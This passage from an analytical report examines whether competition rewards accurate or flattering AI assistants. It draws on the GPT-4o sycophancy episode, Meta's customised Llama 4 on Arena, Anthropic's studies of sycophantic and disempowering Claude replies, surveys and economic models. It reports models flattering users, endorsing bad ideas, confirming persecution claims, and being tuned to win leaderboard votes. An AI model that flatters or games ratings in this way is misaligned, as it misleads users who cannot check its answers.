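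Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI restored. The company didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Both sides of the argument about competition can cite this case. The flattering version scored better on ratings and return visits, so a company that followed either measure would have released it, as OpenAI did. But users noticed the change within two days, although OpenAI had expected it to be subtle and hadn't announced it. The people who complained may have differed from those in the test. An average of clicks also hides strong dislike among a minority, and praise that pleases someone in one answer may annoy them by the twentieth. OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to distinguish between these explanations.

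Most of the examples that spread online involved ideas the user already knew were bad. One person mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The programmer Willison quotes its response to a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick: "It's not just smart — it's genius." These users could recognise the flattery because they knew what an honest answer would be. Their complaints don't show that people noticed when ChatGPT endorsed a plausible mistake.

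### Return visits as a measure of quality

OpenAI had trained on users' preferences before the thumbs signal. According to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. OpenAI used the results to train GPT-4o, and staff called the method "local user preference optimization".

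People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily in this way did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put one of these versions on Arena anonymously, it did far better than expected. The training also increased the number of daily users, a rise that one of the people called "a 'wow' bump".

This is some of the most direct public evidence that preference training can win users without making a model more capable. But the evidence is limited, because the insiders are unnamed and give no figures, and GPT-4o's ability to handle images and audio may also have attracted people. Users can also have good reasons to prefer a model that is no better at science, such as clearer email drafts. The insiders didn't say that the training made the model less accurate.

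An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is probably often true, but people may also come back because the assistant praised them, or because they haven't found out that its last answer, about their taxes for instance, was wrong.

Heavy use can be a bad sign, so a company can't treat it as proof that its product is helping. OpenAI and MIT researchers followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that the use harmed them, because lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more.

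### The protests when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o. It described the new model as "less effusively agreeable". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, in a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, GPT-5 was also better at detecting mental health problems.

Many users were upset by the upgrade. The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* (2025) describes a composer in Paris who began by asking ChatGPT to identify flowers and was soon discussing traumas from his youth. Another user told Altman on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone" they valued as a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and later explained that some of them had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to the new model (OpenAI, 2026).

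It's hard to say how many users wanted the old model. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model for good in February 2026, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, because people had to pay for it and then select it in place of the default. But protests overstate how widespread a complaint is, because satisfied users don't protest. Neither the usage figure nor the protests measure which model most people would have picked without knowing its name.

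The protesters mostly missed a tone, a companion or a familiar tool, and few seem to have been comparing the two models' accuracy. Their reaction made it harder to reduce flattery. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

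Within eight months of the failed update, commercial pressure led OpenAI back to user feedback. In December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on Arena, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The Journal reported that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that they would not become too powerful, and that it balanced them with expert review and testing.

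OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o anyway. It cited low use, but the Journal found that officials had also struggled to contain the model's potential for harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

### Llama 4 and private tests on Arena

In his December memo, Altman set a public target for the work on user signals: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Meta had already shown how a company could pursue that target. In its April 2025 announcement of the Llama 4 models, which Willison quotes, Meta credited an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena rating of 1417, which put that version in second place.

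The Maverick model that people could download was a different version. It ranked 32nd once Arena had tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which it tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

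Meta denied training its models on test questions and blamed uneven quality on early technical problems. But The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain little of the 30-place difference between the two versions. The rest could come from a friendlier tone or better content. The difference in ratings may also be small, because many models on Arena have nearly equal ratings.

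At release, the model ranked 15th of 101 on the index that Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* uses to combine many benchmarks. Voters seem to have ranked the customised version higher than this and the standard version lower, though the lists cover different models, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable. Nobody in this dispute compared the accuracy of the two versions' answers, so the case shows only that customising a model can win votes, not that Meta gave up accuracy to win them.

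Meta had also been testing many versions before it chose one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private Meta models on Arena shortly before the release, and 10 from Google over three months. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models to show how far luck can raise a company's best score. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

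LMArena replied that the margins of error of the two scores overlapped, as one would expect from identical models. Both sides therefore agree that the gap was due to chance, but they disagree about how much a company can gain from such chance differences. Singh and colleagues estimate the gain with a simulation, and their paper puts it at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that they chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

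LMArena is probably right that fresh votes soon remove the effect of luck, but real differences in appeal remain. Two different versions of a larger model that Singh and colleagues submitted, both strong candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097. If a company accurately measures 27 versions whose true ratings have a standard deviation of ten points, the most popular will be about 20 points above the average version, and it will keep that lead as new votes come in.

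LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Whether it improves accuracy depends on why voters prefer one version to another. If the 27 versions have the same factual knowledge and differ mainly in style, choosing the most popular one amounts to another round of preference training, with the same risks.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. Increasing its share of the training mix from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test with prompts similar to Arena's, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

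Most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, while LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena did change its rules. It promised to state explicitly that any company may test several versions. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the new score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived.

### Ratings of real conversations with Claude

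Anthropic, which makes Claude, has studied ratings from everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might disempower users by leading them to false beliefs, making their moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that should reflect their own values. In some conversations, Claude answered elaborate claims of persecution with "CONFIRMED". Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

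The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was similar in every subject area, so the higher share wasn't simply due to people rating chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

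In the few conversations where the harm seemed to have actually happened, ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. Some users in the second group had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Their low ratings partly reflect the method, because the classifiers often recognised this kind of harm from the user's regret. Still, users who had been misled without realising it had no reason to click thumbs-down, and most did not.

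These results are correlations from one company's assistant. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Few users rate replies at all, and a classifier can mislabel an unusual true story as a delusion.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether preference training passes this tendency on to models. They had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers then chose among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so it neither reproduced the bias in users' feedback nor made disempowering answers less common.

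A second study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measured sycophancy directly. The researchers took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. An AI grader judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

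| Conversations asking for guidance | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All | 9% |
| About relationships | 25% |
| About spirituality | 38% |
| User pushed back against Claude | 18% |
| User didn't push back | 9% |

Relationships were the subject of 12% of these conversations but, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Users also pushed back most often on this subject. Claude usually has only one person's account of what happened, and a user who objects is again asking it to take their side.

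Anthropic's 9% isn't comparable to the much higher approval rates Cheng and colleagues found, because they counted any clear approval of the user's actions, while Anthropic counted only excessive agreement. The grader was a version of Claude, which might grade Claude's habits leniently, although staff checked a small sample by hand.

Anthropic used the findings to change its training. It invented scenarios based on the ways people push back and had another copy of Claude grade the answers by the company's written principles rather than users' ratings. It then tested its next models by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement.

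### Complaints that a model has got worse

Users of every major assistant complain from time to time that it has become worse, and sometimes they are right. In August and early September 2025, many people reported that Claude's answers had deteriorated. According to InfoQ (2025), the decline at first looked like normal variation in performance. Anthropic then found three separate faults in the systems that run Claude.

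The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system pick lower-quality responses more often than it should have. The faults began in early August, but Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not announce their causes until 12 September. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice them.

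Users therefore detected a decline that the company's own checks had missed, but they couldn't tell what had caused it. Anthropic felt it necessary to say that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. At least some of the symptoms were easy for anyone to see, such as stray characters in the middle of a sentence. A fault that made Claude slightly more likely to get a tax rule wrong might have drawn no complaints.

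People also complain when a model hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that Arena voters became harder to please even when the models stayed the same. Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies of a model, and their results show that chance alone can make one copy look better than another.

A sudden rise in complaints can therefore be strong evidence, even though a single complaint is weak evidence. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, and in a normal week one in 10,000 complains that it has got worse. That makes 1,000 complaints about an unchanged model. If a fault then affects 5% of users and one in 500 of them complains, another 1,000 arrive. The company can see that the total has doubled, but a user who reads individual posts to choose an assistant can't tell which ones describe a real fault.

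### Written rules and lawsuits

Companies consider more than what users choose. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and the version in force in April 2025 already opposed sycophancy. Fortune quotes the Model Spec's statement that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". The GPT-4o update broke this rule because no test in the release process checked for sycophancy. OpenAI has since added such tests and promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to delay its release.

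Lawsuits may add another kind of pressure. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and PolitiFact reports that seven more plaintiffs sued in November. The claims include wrongful death and negligence. According to the Journal report that Low reproduces, families accuse OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety with GPT-4o. OpenAI says it is still unclear how much AI causes such crises, and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. It also says it has worked with mental health experts and moved some conversations to safer models.

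These are allegations, but lawsuits can draw a company's attention to rare disasters that barely affect its average rating. They are much less likely to draw attention to ordinary mistakes, because someone who loses a few hundred dollars to a wrong answer about tax will seldom sue and may never learn the answer was wrong.

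## What users say they want and which assistants they choose

Most people never vote in an arena or rate an answer, but they still choose which assistant to use. If they care about accuracy and can detect it, the more accurate assistants should gain users. Surveys give some idea of whether people care, and usage data show which assistants they choose.

### Accuracy as a reason to use an assistant

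Doubts about accuracy keep many people away from chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 51% said they didn't use a chatbot. Of these non-users, 45% said "I don't trust them to give accurate information" was a major reason, and another 30% said it was a minor one. More of them cited lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal information (54%) as major reasons. Among people who did use chatbots, 58% thought it made them better informed, and 10% thought it made them less informed.

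Accuracy seems to matter less when people choose between assistants. *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* reports a September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults for Which?, a British consumer group. When asked for "the reasons you took up using them", users of every tool most often said that it was free. Among ChatGPT users, 46% said it was well known and 28% mentioned the quality of its results. Only 20% of Copilot users and 19% of Meta AI users mentioned quality.

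This question probably understates how much people care about accuracy. It is about why they started, and few could have known then how good the results would be. Also, people who think all assistants are about equally accurate have no reason to choose between them on accuracy, even if they care about it a lot.

There is less survey evidence on whether people mind an assistant that agrees with them. Pew's published questions don't cover this. The closest question in the Which? survey is about bias, and only 30% of people who search with AI considered the tools reasonably or largely unbiased. But people who suspect bias in general may not notice it in a particular conversation. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people rated a chatbot as unbiased when it took their side.

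### How far people trust assistants

Published figures for trust range from 6% to 72%, depending on who answers and what they are asked. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report (2026) used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to Press Gazette, a fifth of them said they trust answers from AI chatbots, but only 6% did in the UK. Among people who already use chatbots, 44% trusted the news chatbots deliver, according to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026).

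Which? found that 47% of people who search with AI trust the results to a reasonable or great extent. When asked about the specific tool they used, between 70% and 72% of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot users said they trusted it a fair amount or a lot.

Leaving out non-users explains only part of the difference between the two British figures. About 51% of UK adults search with AI, so the 47% of them who trust it make up 24% of all adults. Even if nobody else trusts it, that is four times the Reuters Institute's figure. The rest of the difference probably comes from the wording and subject of the questions, since people may trust a chatbot with a recipe but not with the news.

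Trust in a brand also partly reflects how well people know it. Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) found that 29% of people across six countries trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Gemini, 12% trusted Copilot, and 12% trusted Meta AI. Most other brands scored below 10%, mainly because few people had heard of them.

### How many people say they check

In the same six countries, a third of people said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never do. In the 2026 survey, 42% of those who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through. iMEdD Lab reports a figure of 4%, but that is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, most of whom don't get news from chatbots. The two figures are consistent if about one in ten respondents uses chatbots for news.

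People may also overstate how often they check sources, since participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment usually didn't open the links. Some people who do open a source just want to read more.

Fewer people compare assistants with each other. In the Which? survey, 23% of those who search with AI said they often or always cross-reference one AI tool's results with another's. The figure was 36% among frequent users and 11% among less frequent users. People who cross-reference have the best chance of noticing that two assistants disagree, though they still have to work out which one is wrong.

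### Test scores, popularity and trust

In September 2025, Which? also put 40 common questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, such as warning people to consult a doctor, and combined the marks into an overall score (*ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*). The table compares the test results for four of the tools with the survey results.

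| Assistant | Test score | UK adults who have searched with it | Users who trust it a fair amount or a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 22% | 70–72% |
| Copilot | 68% | 21% | 70–72% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 47% | 70–72% |
| Meta AI | 55% | 18% | 60% |

Perplexity, a less well-known tool, scored highest at 71%. ChatGPT was by far the most popular but scored second lowest, so popularity was a poor guide to quality. Trust was a somewhat better guide, since people trusted Meta AI least and it also scored lowest.

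Users trusted ChatGPT as much as Gemini and Copilot, which scored four or five points higher. The test was small, so this gap could be due to chance, and users may not have missed a real difference. If scores vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of a gap between two tools is about 4.5 points. Meta AI scored 13 or 14 points below Gemini and Copilot, a gap that is much harder to explain by chance.

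One question contained a deliberate mistake. Researchers asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for Isas, which are tax-free British savings accounts, although the limit was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error, while Gemini, Perplexity and Meta AI corrected it. A person who tried only this question would have preferred Meta AI to Copilot, although Copilot did better overall. Like the employee's "I can deduct the spare room, right?", the question has a false premise, so an answer that accepts it is wrong even if it sounds helpful.

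Which? later asked five tools 15 questions about personal finance and published separate scores for accuracy. Gemini scored 67%, Copilot 66%, Google's AI Overviews 61%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 58% each. Perplexity had fallen from first place in the earlier test to joint last. The narrower subject and changes to the tools may partly explain the drop, but Google also reasonably objected that 15 questions were too few. ChatGPT came behind Gemini and Copilot in both tests, so together they are slightly stronger evidence than either test alone that it is less accurate than those two.

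EMARKETER's *Consumers' preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT's lead* reports a YouGov survey in which US consumers who had recently used AI considered ChatGPT and Gemini the two most accurate tools, followed by Claude. ChatGPT was also the most common preference, at 33.7%, ahead of Gemini at 18.2%. People may prefer these tools because they have found them accurate, or they may assume that a widely used tool must be accurate.

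### Defaults, habit and brand

Some people use an AI model without having chosen one. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than the 49% who use chatbots. In the Which? survey, 27% of Gemini users and 26% of Meta AI users said they had started because it was the default in an app. Among Copilot users, 34% had started using it in their personal lives because they had used it at work.

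*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7% and Copilot for 4%. Employers or schools provided 72% of the paid Copilot plans, so many people with paid plans hadn't picked Copilot themselves.

Zou recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and they may be keener on AI than most users. About 32% of the ChatGPT users in the survey had a paid plan, compared with around 5% of all ChatGPT users, according to a 2025 press report.

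Reputation also affects people who have never tried an assistant. Of the people who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it, 54% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, and 60% of Gemini's non-users did the same for Gemini. For Claude, the figure was 41% among non-users and 76% among users. Trying Claude may have raised people's trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it. Zou discusses trust mainly as confidence that a company will handle private information responsibly, so these rankings may have little to do with accuracy.

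Another reason to stay with an assistant is that it may have stored the user's preferences, files and earlier conversations, which a more accurate rival would not have at first.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 people, many of them programmers and students. ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT rated their satisfaction 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come from a competitor. Users may become attached to their first assistant out of habit, but people who have already tried another may also be harder to please.

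### Using several assistants

Many people who use several assistants use each for different tasks, so they learn little about which is more accurate. In Zou's survey, about four in five users had tried a second assistant, and 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task. Someone who uses one assistant for recipes and another for emails never sees both answer the same question.

In Awan and colleagues' more technical sample, 82% of the 170 people who gave full details used at least two assistants. Their satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek was statistically indistinguishable, although the three perform differently on benchmarks. The differences may hardly matter in everyday use, or people may not notice them. Each person also rated only the assistants they had used, and had probably dropped some they disliked.

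Programming is an exception to ChatGPT's large lead. In Zou's survey, 33% of people who used AI for coding had Claude as their main assistant, compared with 39% for ChatGPT. Among all users, only 7% had Claude as their main assistant. This fits the idea that people find better tools when they can test the results. But programmers also follow one another's recommendations, and companies design some products for them, so Claude's popularity among people who code doesn't prove that they detected better answers.

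### Businesses that can measure results

A business that builds a model into its own software can send 1,000 past customer questions to two models and compare their answers with ones it knows to be right. That many questions is enough to distinguish a model that answers 90% correctly from one that answers 85% correctly.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied such buyers using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. They measured use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and rated each model from 0 to 1 on an index of benchmark results.

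Use on OpenRouter moved towards models with higher scores during 2025. The median score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year. The ten most-used models in December handled about 60% of all tokens, and none of them existed in February. Some of this shift could have happened without any testing, because companies often sell a new model at the old one's price and developers upgrade.

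Buyers didn't always choose the best model, however. In December, 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less, although the best model scored above 0.7. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Businesses seem to pay for more capable models mainly where they expect the extra ability to help. These scores measure capability, not factual accuracy.

Brand may influence businesses too. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Yet closed models accounted for about three quarters of use on OpenRouter in December 2025. Buyers may have found differences that the benchmarks don't measure, or they may distrust less familiar names.

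Businesses also tend to settle on one model. The share using more than one rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those sent over 90% of their work to a single model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues think firms using several models are mostly experimenting. A business that has tested two models and kept the better one looks the same in these data as one that never compared them.

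A business that can measure results doesn't always choose the more accurate model. A tax software company has reason to test for correct answers, but a company that runs a role-playing app will probably test which model keeps customers coming back. Its choice then reflects those customers' tastes, including any liking for flattery.

### Demand without defaults or prices

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used Arena votes to estimate how people would choose if they could compare answers freely. The data covered 241,768 comparisons from 2024 and 2025, about half of them in English. Caoui related the votes to each model's benchmark scores and the style of its answers, whereas Fradkin and colleagues used ratings of each answer's accuracy to estimate how much accuracy counts in a vote.

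By these estimates, a model that scores ten points higher on a 100-point benchmark index would win about 58% of votes, excluding ties, against an otherwise identical model. Higher scores on knowledge tests helped with every kind of question. Higher coding scores helped with mathematics and programming but often went with fewer votes for writing and conversation. Voters also disliked tentative answers, which would win only about 45% of votes against neutral ones, again excluding ties.

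Caoui then calculated how much more users benefited from the models available in July 2025 than from those available a year earlier, adjusting the mix of questions to match what people ask ChatGPT. The benefit rose by 38% if people used the best model for each question, and by 54% if each person stuck with one company.

Under the first assumption, better capabilities accounted for 61% of the gain, and changes in style, such as tone, formatting and length, accounted for the rest. Capabilities' share was highest for coding, at 71%, and lower for practical advice, at 56%. People often can't check advice the way they can run code, so they may rely more on style when judging it. But Caoui counted length as style, which may understate the role of capabilities.

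The estimates measure what voters liked, so a convincing wrong answer that wins votes counts as a benefit. They also assume that people know models' benchmark scores when they choose, but few ordinary users do. Caoui notes that Arena attracts researchers and engineers and its voters face no prices or switching costs. The results suggest that people would move towards more capable models if they could easily compare them, but most consumers choose under very different conditions.

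### Why market share is hard to interpret

Suppose one of two assistants is more accurate, 60% of people use whichever comes with their phone, and the other 40% choose for themselves. The table shows the more accurate assistant's share of users.

| How well the active choosers do | The better assistant is the default | The worse assistant is the default |
|---|---|---|
| 70% choose the better assistant | 88% | 28% |
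| They choose at random | 80% | 20% |

Changing the default changes an assistant's market share by 60 points, while how well people who compare the two assistants can detect accuracy changes it by only eight. An assistant could therefore have 80% of the market without having won any of its users through accuracy, or have only 28% even though most people who compared the two chose it.

Changes in market share are more informative than a single figure, but other things often change at the same time. In the YouGov data, the share of US users who preferred Gemini grew by 6.8 percentage points between February and July 2026, while ChatGPT's share fell by 5.9 points. Gemini had done better than ChatGPT in both Which? tests, and users may have noticed. Some of the growth could also have come from advertising, news coverage or a new default. PYMNTS (2026) reports that Google planned to replace Google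 Assistant with Gemini by March 2026, and 37% of people who used AI assistants on smartphones had used Google Assistant.

A company can also lose market share without losing users. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that ChatGPT's share of global users had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May. But *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Smith School, says that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all growing because more people were starting to use assistants.

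A company can remove most of these complications by giving a random group of its users a different model and leaving everything else the same. OpenAI did this before the GPT-4o update, and the more flattering version brought more people back. To find out whether users return more often to the more accurate model, a company would also have to check the accuracy of a sample of answers from each model.

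## Economic models of competition for users who cannot check

Market data show only how companies behaved with the users they had. To study how those companies would behave if users judged answers differently, economists build models that specify what users can see and what companies want. They then work out the equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

### Sources that confirm what people expect

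In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) modelled a similar problem in news, where outlets want to be known for accuracy but audiences can't easily check them. According to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, they found that the wish to look accurate can be enough to produce biased news, even without audiences' liking for agreeable stories, the influence of reporters' own views or political pressure.

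For example, the employee with the spare room thinks it 60% likely that the rent is deductible, and the likelier answer to questions like this is in fact true 60% of the time. A perfect assistant always knows the rule, and a weaker one gets it right 70% of the time. If both report what they find, the perfect assistant says yes 60% of the time and the weaker one 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), so a yes is slight evidence of quality. An employee who starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely should be 53% sure of having the perfect assistant after a yes, and 47% sure after a no.

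The company behind the weaker assistant can exploit this. When the assistant's evidence points to no, that answer is 61% likely to be right, but saying yes still makes the assistant look better. This strategy works even if the employee reasons well and doesn't enjoy being agreed with.

Later feedback changes the weaker assistant's incentives, because only the weaker kind is ever wrong. If the employee always learns the truth, a correct answer raises their confidence that the assistant is the stronger kind to 59%, and a wrong answer lowers it to zero. When the weaker assistant's evidence points to no, honestly answering no then leads to an average confidence of 36%, compared with 23% for answering yes. In this example, honesty is the better strategy if the employee learns the truth more than about 32% of the time.

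Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less bias when audiences get independent evidence of the truth, and find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias. If the employee would discover the truth 20% of the time alone, and a rival assistant independently exposes it 20% of the time, the combined chance is 36%, which is enough to make honesty the better strategy. A rival helps less if it makes the same mistakes, as different models often do.

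The model also predicts that bias will be worse in stories whose outcomes take time to emerge, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006). The outcome of much tax advice is also slow to emerge, since an audit may come years later or never.

### Trusting sources that share one's mistakes

People who never learn the truth can still compare a source with their own reasoning. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who judge sources this way and shows that a small bias in their reasoning can cause large differences in which sources they trust.

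Some arithmetic shows how a small bias can grow. Take a user who is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and assumes that their own mistakes have nothing to do with the assistant's. They expect to agree with an assistant of accuracy *a* on

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a

of questions. An assistant that is 90% accurate and makes independent mistakes will agree with them 58% of the time, and they will correctly infer that it is 90% accurate. Another assistant is only 85% accurate but leans slightly towards the user's own mistakes, so that it agrees with them 59% of the time instead of 57%. The user will infer that this one is 95% accurate.

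The user divides by 0.2 to estimate accuracy from agreement, so two extra points of agreement make them overestimate the assistant's accuracy by ten points. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the divisor is 0.6, and the same two points add only about three. The least accurate users, who most need an assistant's help, are therefore the easiest to mislead in this way.

Gentzkow and colleagues find that seeing diverse sources doesn't necessarily help either, because people who do can disagree about as much as people who see only like-minded sources. People may also become overconfident in their own reasoning, presumably because the sources they have come to trust keep confirming it.

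### Looking as reliable as advertised

A company usually advertises its model's best results, such as its score on a mathematics test, and someone with a tax question learns very little from them. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, study a company that wants its model to look as reliable on the user's topic as it does in the advertisement. The company gains nothing directly from agreeing with the user.

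In their model, the user asks for a number and already has a rough expectation of it. The assistant combines that expectation with its own evidence:

best estimate = expectation + precision × (evidence − expectation).

Precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the evidence is more reliable. If the employee expects a tax refund of $1,000 and the evidence points to $1,800, a model with a precision of 0.5 should answer $1,400 and one with a precision of 0.9 should answer $1,720. More reliable models give answers further from what the employee expects, so a less reliable model can look better by giving an answer further from $1,000 than its evidence justifies.

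Cheng and Reshidi work out how much exaggeration is best for the company. Let A be the advertised precision, D the precision on the user's topic, and *c* the share of answers that users check, whatever the answer is. The company should multiply the distance between the user's expectation and the model's honest estimate by the factor *k* that solves

1/k − (D/A)k = cD(k − 1)/(1 − A).

The left side is the benefit of exaggerating slightly more, which makes the answers look more like those of the advertised model. The right side is the resulting loss, because a check will show that the answer is further from the truth.

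Suppose D = 0.5 and A = 0.9. The prior precision, which measures how firm the user's expectation is, cancels out of the formula, so it can be set to 1. If nobody checks, k is √(0.9/0.5), or about 1.34, and the model reports $1,537 instead of the honest $1,400. Its answers then vary exactly as much as the advertised model's would. If users check every answer, k falls to about 1.07 and the model reports $1,427.

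Checking never brings k down to 1, the value for an honest answer. At k = 1, the right side of the equation is zero because there is no distortion for users to find, while the left side is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 0.44. A tiny exaggeration therefore benefits the company and loses it almost nothing. In this example, the company gains about 17 times as much as it loses from a 1% exaggeration, even when users check everything.

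Cheng and Reshidi prove that no other pattern of checking makes complete honesty the best policy either. The risk of a check would have to cancel the incentive to distort at every answer. As an answer gets further from what the user expects, its likelihood under the advertised model, relative to the weaker one, grows without limit. The damage a check does to an honest answer is limited, so the risk of a check cannot cancel the incentive everywhere.

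### When users check only what surprises them

Many users presumably check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. A check hurts a company that serves a weaker model than it advertises, even when the answer is honest, because the weaker model's honest answers tend to be further from the truth than the advertised model's would be. The company therefore has a reason to keep answers close to what users expect. If the difference in checking is large enough, its best policy is to make at least some answers sycophantic, moving them closer to the user's view than the evidence warrants.

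Suppose the precisions are the same as before, users check every very surprising answer, and checking rises steeply as answers move away from what users expect. Cheng and Reshidi's condition then guarantees some sycophancy if users check fewer than about 75% of the answers that match their expectations. In the paper's example, D is 0.3, A is 0.97, and users check up to a quarter of surprising answers but almost none of the expected ones. The best policy is sycophantic in about 85% of cases and exaggerates in the rest. If users checked a quarter of all answers, however surprising, the best policy would exaggerate every answer by about 19%.

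The model also predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. Sycophancy declines where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised. It also declines where the assistant has almost no information, because answers that were all close to the user's view would expose the assistant. Sycophancy becomes more widespread as the advertised precision approaches 1, so in this model a high mathematics score can make an assistant's tax advice more sycophantic.

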